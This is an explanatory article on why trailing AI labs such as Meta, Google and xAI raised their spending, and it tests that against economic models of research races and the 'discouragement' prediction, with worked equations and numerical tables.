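# Why AI labs that fell behind spent more: catch-up spending and the discouragement prediction

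## Trailing AI labs and the prediction that they should spend less

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents that write software. Since about 1980, economists have modelled contests of this kind, in which rival firms pay for research in the hope of getting to a valuable product first. Many of their models predict that a firm that falls behind will cut its effort, but several AI companies that fell behind in the 2020s increased theirs.

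Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest example of a company that spent more after falling behind. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, the new generation of its flagship model, to a poor reception. Its executives denied that they had exaggerated the model's test results, according to ITPro's *‘In the model race, it still trails’*, and the forecasting firm FutureSearch later called the model "a bust". Meta's capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, came to $72 billion that year. In January 2026 the company forecast capex of up to $135 billion for the year ahead as it raced to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*. By October the forecast was $135 billion to $145 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue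 surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

The discouragement prediction is that a firm invests less in research the further it is behind its rival, because the same spending does less to raise its chance of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gets $100 billion. A firm level with its rival might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by spending another $10 billion. Those 15 points are worth $15 billion, so the firm should spend the money. A firm two years behind might only go from 5% to 10% for the same $10 billion. That gain is worth $5 billion, so the firm is better off not spending the money. Formal models of research races derive this result from explicit assumptions about how firms progress and what the winner gets.

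The prediction is that a firm would spend less if it were further behind the leader, with everything else held fixed. If the prize is growing quickly, a discouraged firm may well spend more than it did last year, but still less than it would have spent if it were level with the leader.

### What a frontier lab does and what it buys

The frontier is the capability level of the best AI models available at a given time, and a frontier lab is a developer working at or near it. A trailing lab is one whose best model is clearly behind the frontier. Economists call any firm that is behind its competitors a laggard.

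To make a model, a lab passes enormous amounts of text, code and images through a neural network, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts the material well. It then trains the model further on tasks such as mathematics problems, programming and office work, rewarding good results. This training occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers need more chips for smaller experiments that help them decide what to try at full scale, and answering customers also uses chips.

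A lab's largest purchase is compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run its models. A leading AI chip sells for roughly $30,000 or more, so the chips for a data centre with 100,000 of them cost $3 billion or more, not counting the building, networking or power supply. The amount of compute a lab needs to keep up also keeps growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A lab that bought the same number of chips every year would have a rapidly shrinking share of the total.

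Labs also bid against each other for a small pool of experienced researchers. They pay for data too, including licences for published text and the time of programmers, doctors and other experts who write and grade examples. Sometimes a lab buys a whole company and gets both its people and its product. SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion in stock. That figure comes from *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

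Capex is only a rough measure of these costs. It leaves out most salaries, as well as rent for someone else's data centre, so a lab without its own data centres can spend billions on compute and report little capex. Companies also define it differently. Meta (2026), for example, includes the principal it repays on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Capex also includes a lot of spending that has nothing to do with catching up. Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google uses many of its chips to serve cloud customers.

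### How far behind is a lab?

Analysts usually measure AI models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of abilities, so analysts combine several into an index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) builds its Intelligence Index from nine tests and weights four areas equally: office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

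Analysts often convert index points into months, because points mean little to most people. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. On October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 and the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. That three-point gap is about two and a half months. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Argon had not changed, but it was now eight points behind, or almost seven months.

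Labs release models every few weeks or months, so measured progress comes in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three ways to estimate a lag from these jumps. Matching the trailing model with the frontier model just above it in ability makes the lag look too short, and matching it with the frontier model just below makes the lag look too long. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth lines to both sets of scores and measure the distance between them.

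The choice of measure can matter a lot. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and its questions can leak into the training data. The sample was small (about 110 data points), but the problem applies to any lab that wants to look closer to the frontier than it is.

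Meta's position shows how much a lab's ranking can depend on the choice of tests. On October 12, 2026, it launched Muse Wonder, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, called "our first frontier model" in the company's quarterly results (Meta, 2026). Meta had also described a Llama model as frontier-level in 2024, so a lab's own labels are a poor guide to its position. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the larger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, and GPT-6 Astra scored three points lower. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis replaced or revised several of the tests. Astra rose to second place with 57, Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Argon came sixth with 50. The revision also widened the gap between the best open-weight model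 and the leader from 3 points to 12.

Google took first place the next day with a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try at the time. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon leads four of the nine tests but trails Claude Opus 5.5 on coding agents. On AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on office work, it scored 1609, below xAI's Grok 4.7 (1638) and Meta's Muse Wonder (1659). So two labs with a reputation for trailing were ahead of the overall leader at a commercially important kind of work. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) advertises a model that "leads on personal and professional agents", though Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored 1812 on AA-Briefcase the day before.

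Rankings in which users choose between two models' answers give yet another ordering. Souissi (2026) noted in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in this kind of vote.

A company can have many users or high revenue and still trail in AI. Google already had billions of search users when ChatGPT made it look slow in late 2022. Meta took in just over $200 billion in 2025, though hardly anyone ranked its model near the top. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro in early 2026 that Meta was ahead in smart glasses, "but in the model race, it still trails".

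There is no agreed number of months by which a lab must lag to count as trailing. A gap of two or three months can vanish with the next release, and forecasters tend to put little weight on it. FutureSearch, for example, treated Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as effectively tied around the turn of 2026, and placed only xAI and Meta clearly behind.

[Correction: the paragraph above contains a garbled sentence, and this one should replace it. Two paragraphs on open-weight models earlier, the S20 marker should also enclose the title, *How far behind are open models*, instead of the finding.]

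There is no agreed cutoff for how many months behind a lab must be to count as trailing. A gap of two or three months can close with the next release. FutureSearch treated Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as effectively tied around the turn of 2026, and placed only xAI and Meta clearly behind.

### Spending more, stopping, or buying from a rival

Escalation here means that a firm spends more, hires more or reorganises after learning that it is behind. Meta did all three. It raised its capital spending, and in the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg reorganised its AI work and hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

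A trailing lab can also stop, or buy from a rival. Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, gave up the race in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini models for its assistant, Siri. Stopping fits the discouragement prediction. Buying fits it fairly well too, since the company saves most of the research cost and still has something to offer its customers. The prediction is harder to reconcile with Google, Meta and xAI, which all spent more after falling behind.

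| Lab | When it was behind | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Google | November 2022 (ChatGPT) to about November 2025 (Gemini 3), and again for much of 2026 | Merged its two AI research groups and built Gemini |
| Meta | April 2025 (Llama 4) to about October 2026 (Muse Wonder) | Set up a new lab and nearly doubled capex |
| xAI | 2023, when it was founded, to about August 2026, with a close approach in mid-2025 | Built its Colossus data centres at great speed |

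The end dates are uncertain, for the same reasons that any lag is hard to measure. xAI's is the most striking. Its Grok 4.3 ranked 17th on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2026, and in August Grok 4.6 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two points behind the leader, as 第一财经 reported. The rank of 17th overstates how far behind xAI was, because one lab can hold several places with versions of its models. Still, a lab that can catch up that much in three months has less reason to see the prize as distant.

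### The whole industry was spending more

Meta's doubled capex looks less remarkable when compared with other companies' spending. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whose figures Gerut reports, expected capex on technology infrastructure to rise 96%, from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Analysts' consensus for Meta was about $140 billion, up 94% from $72 billion. If Otto's totals include Meta, its share was about 18% in both years. The boom also began before Llama 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capex at the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

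A rise in spending at a trailing lab therefore doesn't by itself show that the lab was responding to being behind. Meta might have spent the same $140 billion if Llama 4 had succeeded. It might even have spent more, in which case the discouragement prediction would be right but the headline figures would not show it. The figures do rule out the cruder idea that a lab that falls behind drops out of the spending race, since Meta's 18% held steady.

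The timing of Meta's spending gives a little more evidence that it was reacting to a setback. ITPro reports that Meta was set to spend around $60 billion in 2025 and raised the figure to as much as $72 billion later that year, which fits a reaction to Llama 4's disappointing release. But data centres take years to plan and build, so some of any year's capital spending reflects earlier decisions. Meta may also have been responding to its rivals' budgets, since Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, were spending $80 billion to $90 billion in the same year, and Amazon forecast more than $100 billion. Hiring and reorganisation are easier to tie to a particular setback, because a company can start them within weeks and its rivals' budgets do not explain them.

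## Models in which the firm behind gives up

Whether Meta's spending contradicts the discouragement prediction depends partly on which version of the prediction we test. Economists have derived several versions since the early 1980s, and their models differ in some of their predictions about what a trailing firm will do.

In the first formal models of research races, no firm can fall behind, because a firm's chance of making a discovery depends only on its current spending, regardless of its past work. A firm can fall behind only if progress accumulates, and later models differ mainly in how it accumulates.

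### How a small lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms competing for a patent. Each firm pays the same fixed cost for every month of research, and its chance of making the discovery rises with the total time it has spent on the problem. One firm starts a little earlier. A firm pursuing the patent alone can expect to profit, but if both start from scratch and keep going until one succeeds, both can expect to lose money.

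In this race the later firm never starts, however small the earlier firm's lead. If both kept going, their prospects would improve as they learned, and at some point the earlier firm would expect a profit even against a rival, so it would have no reason to quit. The later firm, with less experience, would still expect a loss and would have to drop out. It foresees this, so it stays out from the beginning. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

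Discovery is partly luck, so a firm that is a week behind has almost the same chance of winning as the leader. It still gives up, because both firms gain experience at the same speed and it can never become the favourite. The result also requires a prize too small for both firms to expect a profit if they race to the end. Otherwise, neither could drive the other out. An investor who expects several AI labs to be profitable is therefore assuming a kind of race that this model does not cover.

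Competition can survive if the follower has a way to leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues give two examples. In the first, research has two stages, and a follower becomes the favourite if it gets lucky and finishes the first stage first. In the second, firms see each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader reacts. Each firm in this second model decides every period whether to stop, advance one step or advance two, and advancing two steps costs more than twice as much as advancing one. A firm two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. Firms that are level both advance two steps per period if the finish is close enough.

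A firm one step behind has a harder decision. If the leader were sure that the follower would quit, it would take the slow pace, and the follower could then catch up with a burst of effort. But the follower would quit if it were sure that the leader would go fast. Each firm therefore has to choose at random. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the slow pace costs 5 per period and the fast pace 12, and the leader has three steps left while the follower has four. Under the paper's formulas, the follower quits with 96% probability and the leader goes fast with 68% probability. A firm two steps behind quits however large the prize is.

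### Why the leader spends more

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, let firms choose how hard to work while chance affects how quickly they progress. In their main model, only the gap between the two firms matters, as in a tug-of-war. The leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. The same results hold under certain conditions in a second model, which tracks each firm's progress separately. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, calls this pattern the "discouragement effect" and derives it for a wider range of research costs. A laboratory test, *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), gave the theory only limited support.

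Grossman and Shapiro (1985) explain the result in *Dynamic R&D Competition* with a two-stage race. The leader has finished the first stage, so its next success wins the whole prize, while the follower's next success only draws it level. Drawing level is worth less than half the prize, because the follower would then have a 50% chance of winning and would still have to pay for more research. The leader's position already has some value, which reduces what it gains by winning, but it still gains more from its next success than the follower does, so it spends more.

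If the follower catches up, both firms spend more than before, because the former leader now has more to lose and the follower can win outright. A firm can also reasonably enter the race and then quit as soon as it falls behind, especially if the prize is small or the fixed costs of staying in are high.

Grossman and Shapiro show that a firm that falls behind might spend more than it did at the start, because the leader speeds up and the follower responds, though it would still spend less than the leader. They never saw such an increase in simulations covering a wide range of costs, prizes and interest rates. In a typical run, the new leader sped up and its rival slowed down or quit.

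These differences in effort tend to widen the gap. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls this "increasing dominance". He describes a short, intense battle at the start, after which the winner finishes the project with little pressure from its rival. He thought this fitted the evidence poorly, and in his own model the follower eventually works harder than the leader.

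### Catching up one step at a time

A patent race ends when one firm wins, but AI labs keep releasing better models. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) models industries in which innovation never stops. Each industry has two firms, and each innovation lowers a firm's production costs. Innovation is step-by-step because a firm that is behind has to catch up with its rival before it can take the lead.

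When two firms are neck and neck, they undercut each other's prices, so their combined profit is lower than when one of them is ahead. A firm that is level therefore gains more profit by taking the lead than a firm that is behind gains by catching up. If a single innovation gives the leader nearly all the profit it could ever make, firms do the most research when they are neck and neck.

In the basic version of the model, a laggard tries harder the further behind it is, provided innovations are small. A single success closes any gap, whether the laggard is one step behind or ten, and when innovations are small, each step behind reduces its profit by roughly the same amount. A firm five steps behind therefore has about five times as much to gain from a success as a firm one step behind, and it makes about five times the effort. The exception is an industry whose two products are identical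 to customers. A laggard there earns nothing, and would still earn nothing immediately after drawing level, so it does almost no research.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that one success closes any gap. When Aghion and colleagues made catching up harder with distance, laggards did less research than in the basic version, and leaders did more because their lead was easier to protect. In Piazza and Zheng's *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (2019), a follower one step behind can still overtake the leader, but a follower two steps behind faces such high costs that it stops innovating. Leaders do research partly to push their rivals to that point, and once they succeed, they stop innovating too.

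For AI, the question is whether a lab a year behind can catch up with one good training run or has to repeat most of what the leader did in that year. If one run is enough, these models give little reason to expect labs that are further behind to try less.

### A model simple enough to solve by hand

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses a smaller version of the step-by-step model, in which two firms are either level or one step apart. The lead cannot grow, because whenever the leader innovates, the laggard automatically copies the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore has nothing to gain from research and does none.

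The leader earns a profit of π₁ per year, firms that are level earn π₀ each, and the laggard earns nothing. A firm that makes effort n advances n steps per year on average and spends n²/2 per year, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The laggard can also catch up by copying, at rate h, at no cost.

Let a be the effort of each firm when they are level, and b the laggard's effort. Let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the values of being ahead, level and behind, meaning the future profits, after research costs, that a firm can expect from each position. If the interest rate is r, then:

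- Ahead: rV₁ = π₁ − (b + h)(V₁ − V₀)
- Level: rV₀ = π₀ + a(V₁ − V₀) − a(V₀ − V₋₁) − a²/2
- Behind: rV₋₁ = (b + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − b²/2

Each line sets the annual return on a position equal to its profit, plus the expected gain from advancing, minus the expected loss when the rival advances, minus the cost of research. For example, a leader earns π₁ but loses V₁ − V₀ when the laggard catches up, which happens at rate b + h.

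Firms choose their effort to get the highest value. When effort costs n²/2, a little more of it costs n per unit, so a firm raises its effort until n equals the gain from advancing one step. This means that a = V₁ − V₀ and b = V₀ − V₋₁. Put these into the three equations, set the interest rate close to zero, and subtract the second equation from the first and the third from the second. The result is:

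- a²/2 + ha = π₁ − π₀
- b²/2 + (h + a)b = π₀ + a²/2

Both are quadratic equations, and their positive solutions are:

- a = −h + √(h² + 2(π₁ − π₀))
- b = −(h + a) + √(h² + a² + 2π₁)

The more fiercely level firms compete, the lower their profit, π₀. If they collude fully, they share what a leader would earn, and π₀ is half of π₁. If they undercut each other until neither makes money, π₀ is zero. The table sets π₁ = 1 and rules out copying by setting h = 0.

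| Profit when level (π₀) | Effort when level (a) | Laggard's effort (b) | Spending when level (a²/2) | Laggard's spending (b²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (full collusion) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 0 (fierce competition) | 1.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

As π₀ falls from 0.25 to 0, level firms raise their effort from 1.22 to 1.41. They now earn nothing while level, so they gain more by taking the lead. Aghion and colleagues call this the "escape-competition" effect.

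The laggard's effort falls from 0.65 to 0.59 because drawing level is now worth less. Drawing level brings no immediate profit, and the laggard then faces a rival that will work harder to pull ahead again. The laggard's own chance of taking the lead becomes more valuable, and when there is no copying, this gain exactly offsets the lost profit. The laggard therefore tries less only because its rival would try harder. The paper calls this fall the "Schumpeterian effect", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

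The laggard doesn't give up in any of these cases. Even when drawing level would bring no profit, it makes an effort of 0.59, because it has to draw level before it can lead. Tougher competition cuts its spending by only about 18%, from 0.21 to 0.17. Being behind reduces spending much more. With π₀ at 0.25, a laggard spends 72% less than it would if it were level.

Copying makes the laggard spend less but catch up sooner. If h is 0.5 and π₀ is 0.25, the laggard's effort falls from 0.65 to 0.39, but its total catch-up rate, including copying, rises to 0.89 per year. A trailing lab that learns a lot from published research or from people it hires away could therefore cut its budget without giving up the race.

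### Three claims under one name

These models lead to three claims that are easy to confuse: a firm makes less effort as the gap widens, tougher competition reduces a laggard's effort, and the leader outspends the laggard. No model in the table clearly supports all three.

| Model | Does effort fall as the gap widens? | Does tougher competition cut the laggard's effort? | Does the leader outspend the laggard? |
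|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, 1983 (delayed information) | Yes, and a firm two steps behind quits | The prize is fixed | Yes |
| Harris and Vickers, 1987 | Yes | The prize is fixed | Yes |
| Aghion and colleagues, 2001 | Not always: it can rise with the gap | Yes, if competition is already strong | Only in some cases |
| Aghion and colleagues, 2005 | Yes, from level to one step behind | Yes | No, the leader spends nothing |

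The discouragement prediction is that a lab spends less on research as it falls further behind. The best evidence on it would come from surprises, such as a rival's unexpectedly good model or a disappointing release by the lab itself. A researcher could compare the lab's whole research budget, not just its capex, just before and after the surprise, and then compare that change with the change at other labs over the same months.

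A test of the claim about competition would hold the gap between firms fixed while the amount of money equally good firms can make changed, as it might in a price war between AI labs. Aghion and colleagues used privatisations, European trade reforms and competition rulings in Britain as outside sources of change in competition. But they measured innovation by the patents of whole industries, which doesn't show how much of a change came from laggards. A test for AI would need spending data for individual labs whose distance from the frontier stayed about the same while prices fell.

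The claim about leaders and laggards needs the least data to test, only both firms' research spending at one time, but differences in wealth can distort the comparison. A trailing company with a large advertising business can outspend a leading start-up simply because it has more money, and it may still be spending less than it would if the two were level. The models rule out such differences by giving both firms the same abilities and costs. A laggard that outspends the leader would count against Harris and Vickers, but the 2005 model predicts this result.

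### The assumptions that matter for AI

The 1987 and 2005 models and the first 1983 race share most of the following assumptions, each of which is doubtful for at least some AI companies.

- There are only two firms. In AI there are at least five serious American competitors and several Chinese ones, so a lab can trail the leader and still be ahead of most of its rivals. It may also have to worry about whoever is behind it.
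- Nobody can leapfrog. Aghion and colleagues thought that their main results would survive if a successful laggard gained a small lead straight away, but not necessarily a large one. Muse Wonder moved Meta a long way up the rankings in one release, at least for a few weeks.
- A firm has nothing to lose beyond the prize. The laggard in the 2005 model earns nothing, and its position can't get any worse. Google had a large search business that a better chatbot might damage, which is a losing penalty that the model leaves out.
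- A firm can't recover what it spends. In the models, research money is gone once a firm has spent it. A data centre may have resale value, or the company may be able to use it for something else if its AI model fails.
- Firms have unlimited funds. They can pay for any research that is worth its cost, even while earning nothing. This assumption leads the models to overstate what a start-up with no profits can spend.
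- Managers maximise profit. A founder with voting control might value being at the frontier for its own sake, or might be unwilling to admit defeat.

Tight finances would make a trailing lab spend less than the models predict, but a penalty for losing, resale value and an ambitious founder would all tend to make it spend more. The number of rivals could raise or lower its spending. Later models relax several of these assumptions, and in some of them the trailing firm outspends the leader.

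Even when all their assumptions hold, the models predict strong effort when the gap is small. Level firms spend the most in the 2005 model, and efforts rise as the gap closes in Harris and Vickers. The theory therefore predicts heavy spending by a lab that is two or three months behind, as Google was in October 2026. Meta after Llama 4 and xAI in its first years are harder tests because they were further back. How hard they are depends on how many months of progress make up one step, which the models don't specify. A lab that is six months behind may still be nearly level if a step is a whole generation of AI models, but it could be several steps back if a step is a single release.

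## Model changes that make the firm behind spend more

In the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues, a laggard spends 72% less than a firm level with its rival, assuming that level firms earn a quarter of a leader's profit. Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI, so the results below come from changing them one at a time and solving the model again. The laggard spends more than a level firm if the loss from staying behind is large enough or if its chance of leapfrogging the leader is high enough. Free copying makes the laggard spend less. Resale value can lead it to spend money it would otherwise keep, but a level firm still has more reason to spend.

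### A loss that lasts as long as the firm is behind

A company with an older business can do worse than the laggard in the 2005 model, which earns nothing, because a rival with better technology may take customers it already has. Suppose that this losing penalty costs the laggard L per year until it catches up. Only the laggard's equation changes:

- Behind: rV₋₁ = −L + (b + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − b²/2

The symbols mean the same as before: a is each firm's effort when they are level, b is the laggard's effort, h is the rate of free copying, and π₁ and π₀ are the yearly profits of a leader and a level firm. Firms still choose a = V₁ − V₀ and b = V₀ − V₋₁. With the interest rate close to zero, subtracting the laggard's equation from the level firm's gives:

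- b²/2 + (h + a)b = π₀ + L + a²/2

The equation for a is still a²/2 + ha = π₁ − π₀. Using it to eliminate π₀ and taking the positive solution gives:

- b = −(h + a) + √(h² + a² + 2(π₁ + L))

Encaoua and Ulph (2000), in *Catching-up or leapfrogging?*, solve a similar model in which the laggard has a profit of its own. If that profit is −L and there is no copying or leapfrogging, their solution is the same as this one.

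When the interest rate is close to zero, the penalty doesn't change the effort of level firms. It makes falling behind worse, which makes a lead more valuable, but it also makes the laggard try harder and close the gap sooner. These two effects cancel exactly.

The table uses π₁ = 1, π₀ = 0.25 and h = 0. A level firm makes an effort of 1.22 and spends 0.75 in every row. The last column shows a firm's long-run average profit after research costs, across its years ahead, level and behind.

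| Yearly loss while behind (L) | Laggard's effort (b) | Laggard's spending (b²/2) | Average yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.63 | −0.37 |
| 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.15 | −0.85 |

A loss L equal to the leader's profit π₁ triples the laggard's spending, from 0.21 to 0.63. At L = 1.25 the laggard spends as much as a neck-and-neck firm, and above that it spends more, contrary to the discouragement prediction. These numbers are only illustrative. Without copying, the threshold is 2π₁ − 3π₀, where π₀ is the profit of each level firm. It falls to 0.5 if level firms collude fully and rises to 2 if they compete away all their profit, because drawing level is then worth less.

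Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, explain the outcome of a patent race by two forces, the profit incentive and the competitive threat. The profit incentive is what a firm would gain from innovating if it had no rival. The competitive threat is the difference in the firm's profit between winning and seeing a rival win. In the formula above, L appears only in the sum π₁ + L, the gap between the leader's profit and the laggard's, so a penalty for losing affects spending only through the competitive threat. A search company might expect to make little money from a chatbot and still race hard to build one, because it would lose much more if a rival's chatbot took its users.

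A loss makes the firm behind spend more only if catching up would prevent it. If people replace web searches with chatbots, a search company may lose advertising income whichever chatbot they use. A loss that lowers the company's profit by the same amount whether it is ahead, level or behind doesn't change its effort.

The argument also fails if quitting the race ends the loss. At L = 1, a firm that stays in the race loses 0.37 a year on average, so it would close its lab if it could then earn zero. The same is true for any L above 0.33. The firm with L = 1 stays only if quitting would leave it losing more than 0.37 a year, as it would if it went on losing 1 a year.

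AI companies differ sharply on this condition. Google couldn't have kept its search users away from ChatGPT by closing its AI lab. A start-up that quits can usually stop its losses, and xAI had no older business to protect when it was founded in 2023. A losing penalty could therefore explain Google's spending, and perhaps Meta's, but it is a poor explanation for xAI's. Determining how much Google and Meta stood to lose requires evidence about their main businesses.

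### Copying makes gaps smaller and budgets lower

In the 2005 model, easier copying makes a trailing lab spend less, because it has less reason to pay for progress it may soon get for free. When h, the ease of copying, rises from 0 to 0.5, the trailing lab's spending falls from 0.21 to 0.08, even though it catches up sooner.

Level firms also cut their spending, from 0.75 to 0.34, because a lead doesn't last as long. The two firms are level 35% of the time, compared with 21% without copying. Easy imitation can therefore explain why the gaps between AI labs are small, but not why a lab that is behind would double its capex.

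With copying, a smaller losing penalty is enough to reverse the prediction. At h = 0.5, the laggard spends as much as a level firm once L reaches 0.84, instead of 1.25. The threshold is lower only because level firms spend much less when copying is possible. The laggard's budget at that point is still well below the 0.75 that level firms spend without copying.

### When one success can take the lead

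Encaoua and Ulph also relax the step-by-step assumption. In their model, a successful laggard takes the lead with some probability and otherwise draws level. In their numerical example, as that probability rises from zero to one, the laggard's effort rises from 0.74 to 1.02 and the effort of level firms falls from 1.73 to 0.99, so the laggard ends up trying slightly harder than level firms.

The laggard in that example spends more than a level firm only when leapfrogging is almost certain, because competition between level firms is so fierce that they earn little more than a laggard. If the same equations are solved with π₁ = 1 and π₀ = 0.25, the laggard spends more when its chance of leapfrogging is above about 56%. When leapfrogging is certain, the laggard spends 0.33 and a level firm spends 0.20.

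Much of this reversal comes from level firms spending less. They have less to gain from a lead that a rival can overturn with one success, and less to lose by falling behind. Leapfrogging raises the laggard's own spending by about 60%, from 0.21 to 0.33, whereas a losing penalty of 1 triples it.

Leapfrogging also changes the effect of competition. Tougher competition discourages a laggard that has to draw level first, because it lowers what firms earn when they are level. A laggard that can jump straight into the lead instead compares the leader's profit with its own, and tougher competition widens that difference. Encaoua and Ulph find that tougher competition then increases the laggard's effort, provided leapfrogging is likely enough.

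López-Salido, Goldberg and Chikis (2021), in *Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?*, fitted a model to US data on markups, profits, research spending and innovation. In the model, a successful laggard either advances one step or closes the whole gap at once, and they estimated "a meaningful chance" of the latter. This counts against assuming that laggards normally catch up one step at a time, though the data cover American industry in general, and closing the gap only brings a laggard level with the leader.

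Their paper also gives a reason why a bigger prize might not help a laggard. If laggards can advance only one step at a time, a lower interest rate makes a lasting lead more valuable. Level firms then compete harder for that lead, and the cost of competing with them discourages firms that are behind. If laggards can sometimes close the gap at once, lower interest rates increase innovation. A fast-growing market probably has a similar effect, since it also puts more of the reward in the future. Growth in AI revenue might therefore do little to keep a lab that is far behind in the race unless it has some way to catch up quickly.

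Meta's and xAI's jumps in the rankings in 2026 look like quick catch-ups if we count each release as one success. But Muse Wonder arrived about 18 months after Llama 4, following a reorganisation and a huge increase in capex, so Meta may have paid for many steps of progress to close the gap in a single release.

### Why a distant laggard might choose a long shot

In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, a close follower stays in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, but a distant follower still drops out. A distant follower has more reason to stay if it can try a riskier method than the leader's.

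Suppose a lab is 12 months behind the leader and earns nothing from its models, and would still earn nothing if it were 18 months behind. A conventional research programme would keep it 12 months behind. A risky one has a 10% chance of bringing it level and a 90% chance of leaving it 18 months behind. The risky programme raises the expected gap to 16.2 months, but only that programme could earn the lab any money. A leader has a lot to lose from such a gamble and little to gain.

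Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, prove a version of this result. In their model, two players choose how variable their progress is, but not its average speed. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

A laggard may also choose a method because it differs from the leader's. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses between two paths. If both choose the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The laggard therefore wants to be on a different path, while the leader wants to be on the same one. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often than the laggard does, so on average the laggard falls further behind. If one path is much better, both firms take it.

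Neither model explains why a follower would spend more. In Cabral's model its budget can't change, and Anderson and Cabral's players choose only how much risk to take. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) adds the option of quitting. Each firm pays the same running cost whether it uses a safe method or a risky one, and a follower uses the risky method however poor its average return. It quits once the gap is large enough. It holds on for longer if the prize is large compared with the running cost, and quits sooner if the risky method has a poor average return. Without the risky method, it would quit as soon as it fell even slightly behind. The risky method therefore makes a follower spend for longer, but doesn't raise its yearly budget.

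*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) presents a model in which effort can vary. The follower can use a standard method or a "crazy" one. The standard method gets more expensive the further behind the follower is, because it has to learn more of what the leader already knows. The crazy method costs the same at any distance but succeeds less often for the same effort. One success with either method puts the follower in the lead.

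If the follower has only the standard method, it tries less as the gap grows and eventually stops. If it can also use the crazy method, it switches to that once the gap reaches a certain size, and from then on its effort no longer falls. Andrews' example is the discovery at IBM's Zurich laboratory in the 1980s of a material that conducted electricity without resistance at a record temperature. Most researchers expected the next advance to come from organic compounds, but neither of the two discoverers was an expert in those. They tried a different class of materials, which would have looked unpromising to someone who already knew the standard approach.

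At the gap where the follower switches to the crazy method, it may put in more or less effort than it would have with the standard method. In one of Andrews' simulations, it puts in more but succeeds less often because the crazy method is less productive. Having this fallback also reduces both firms' effort when the gap is small, because falling far behind is less bad for the follower and pulling far ahead is less rewarding for the leader.

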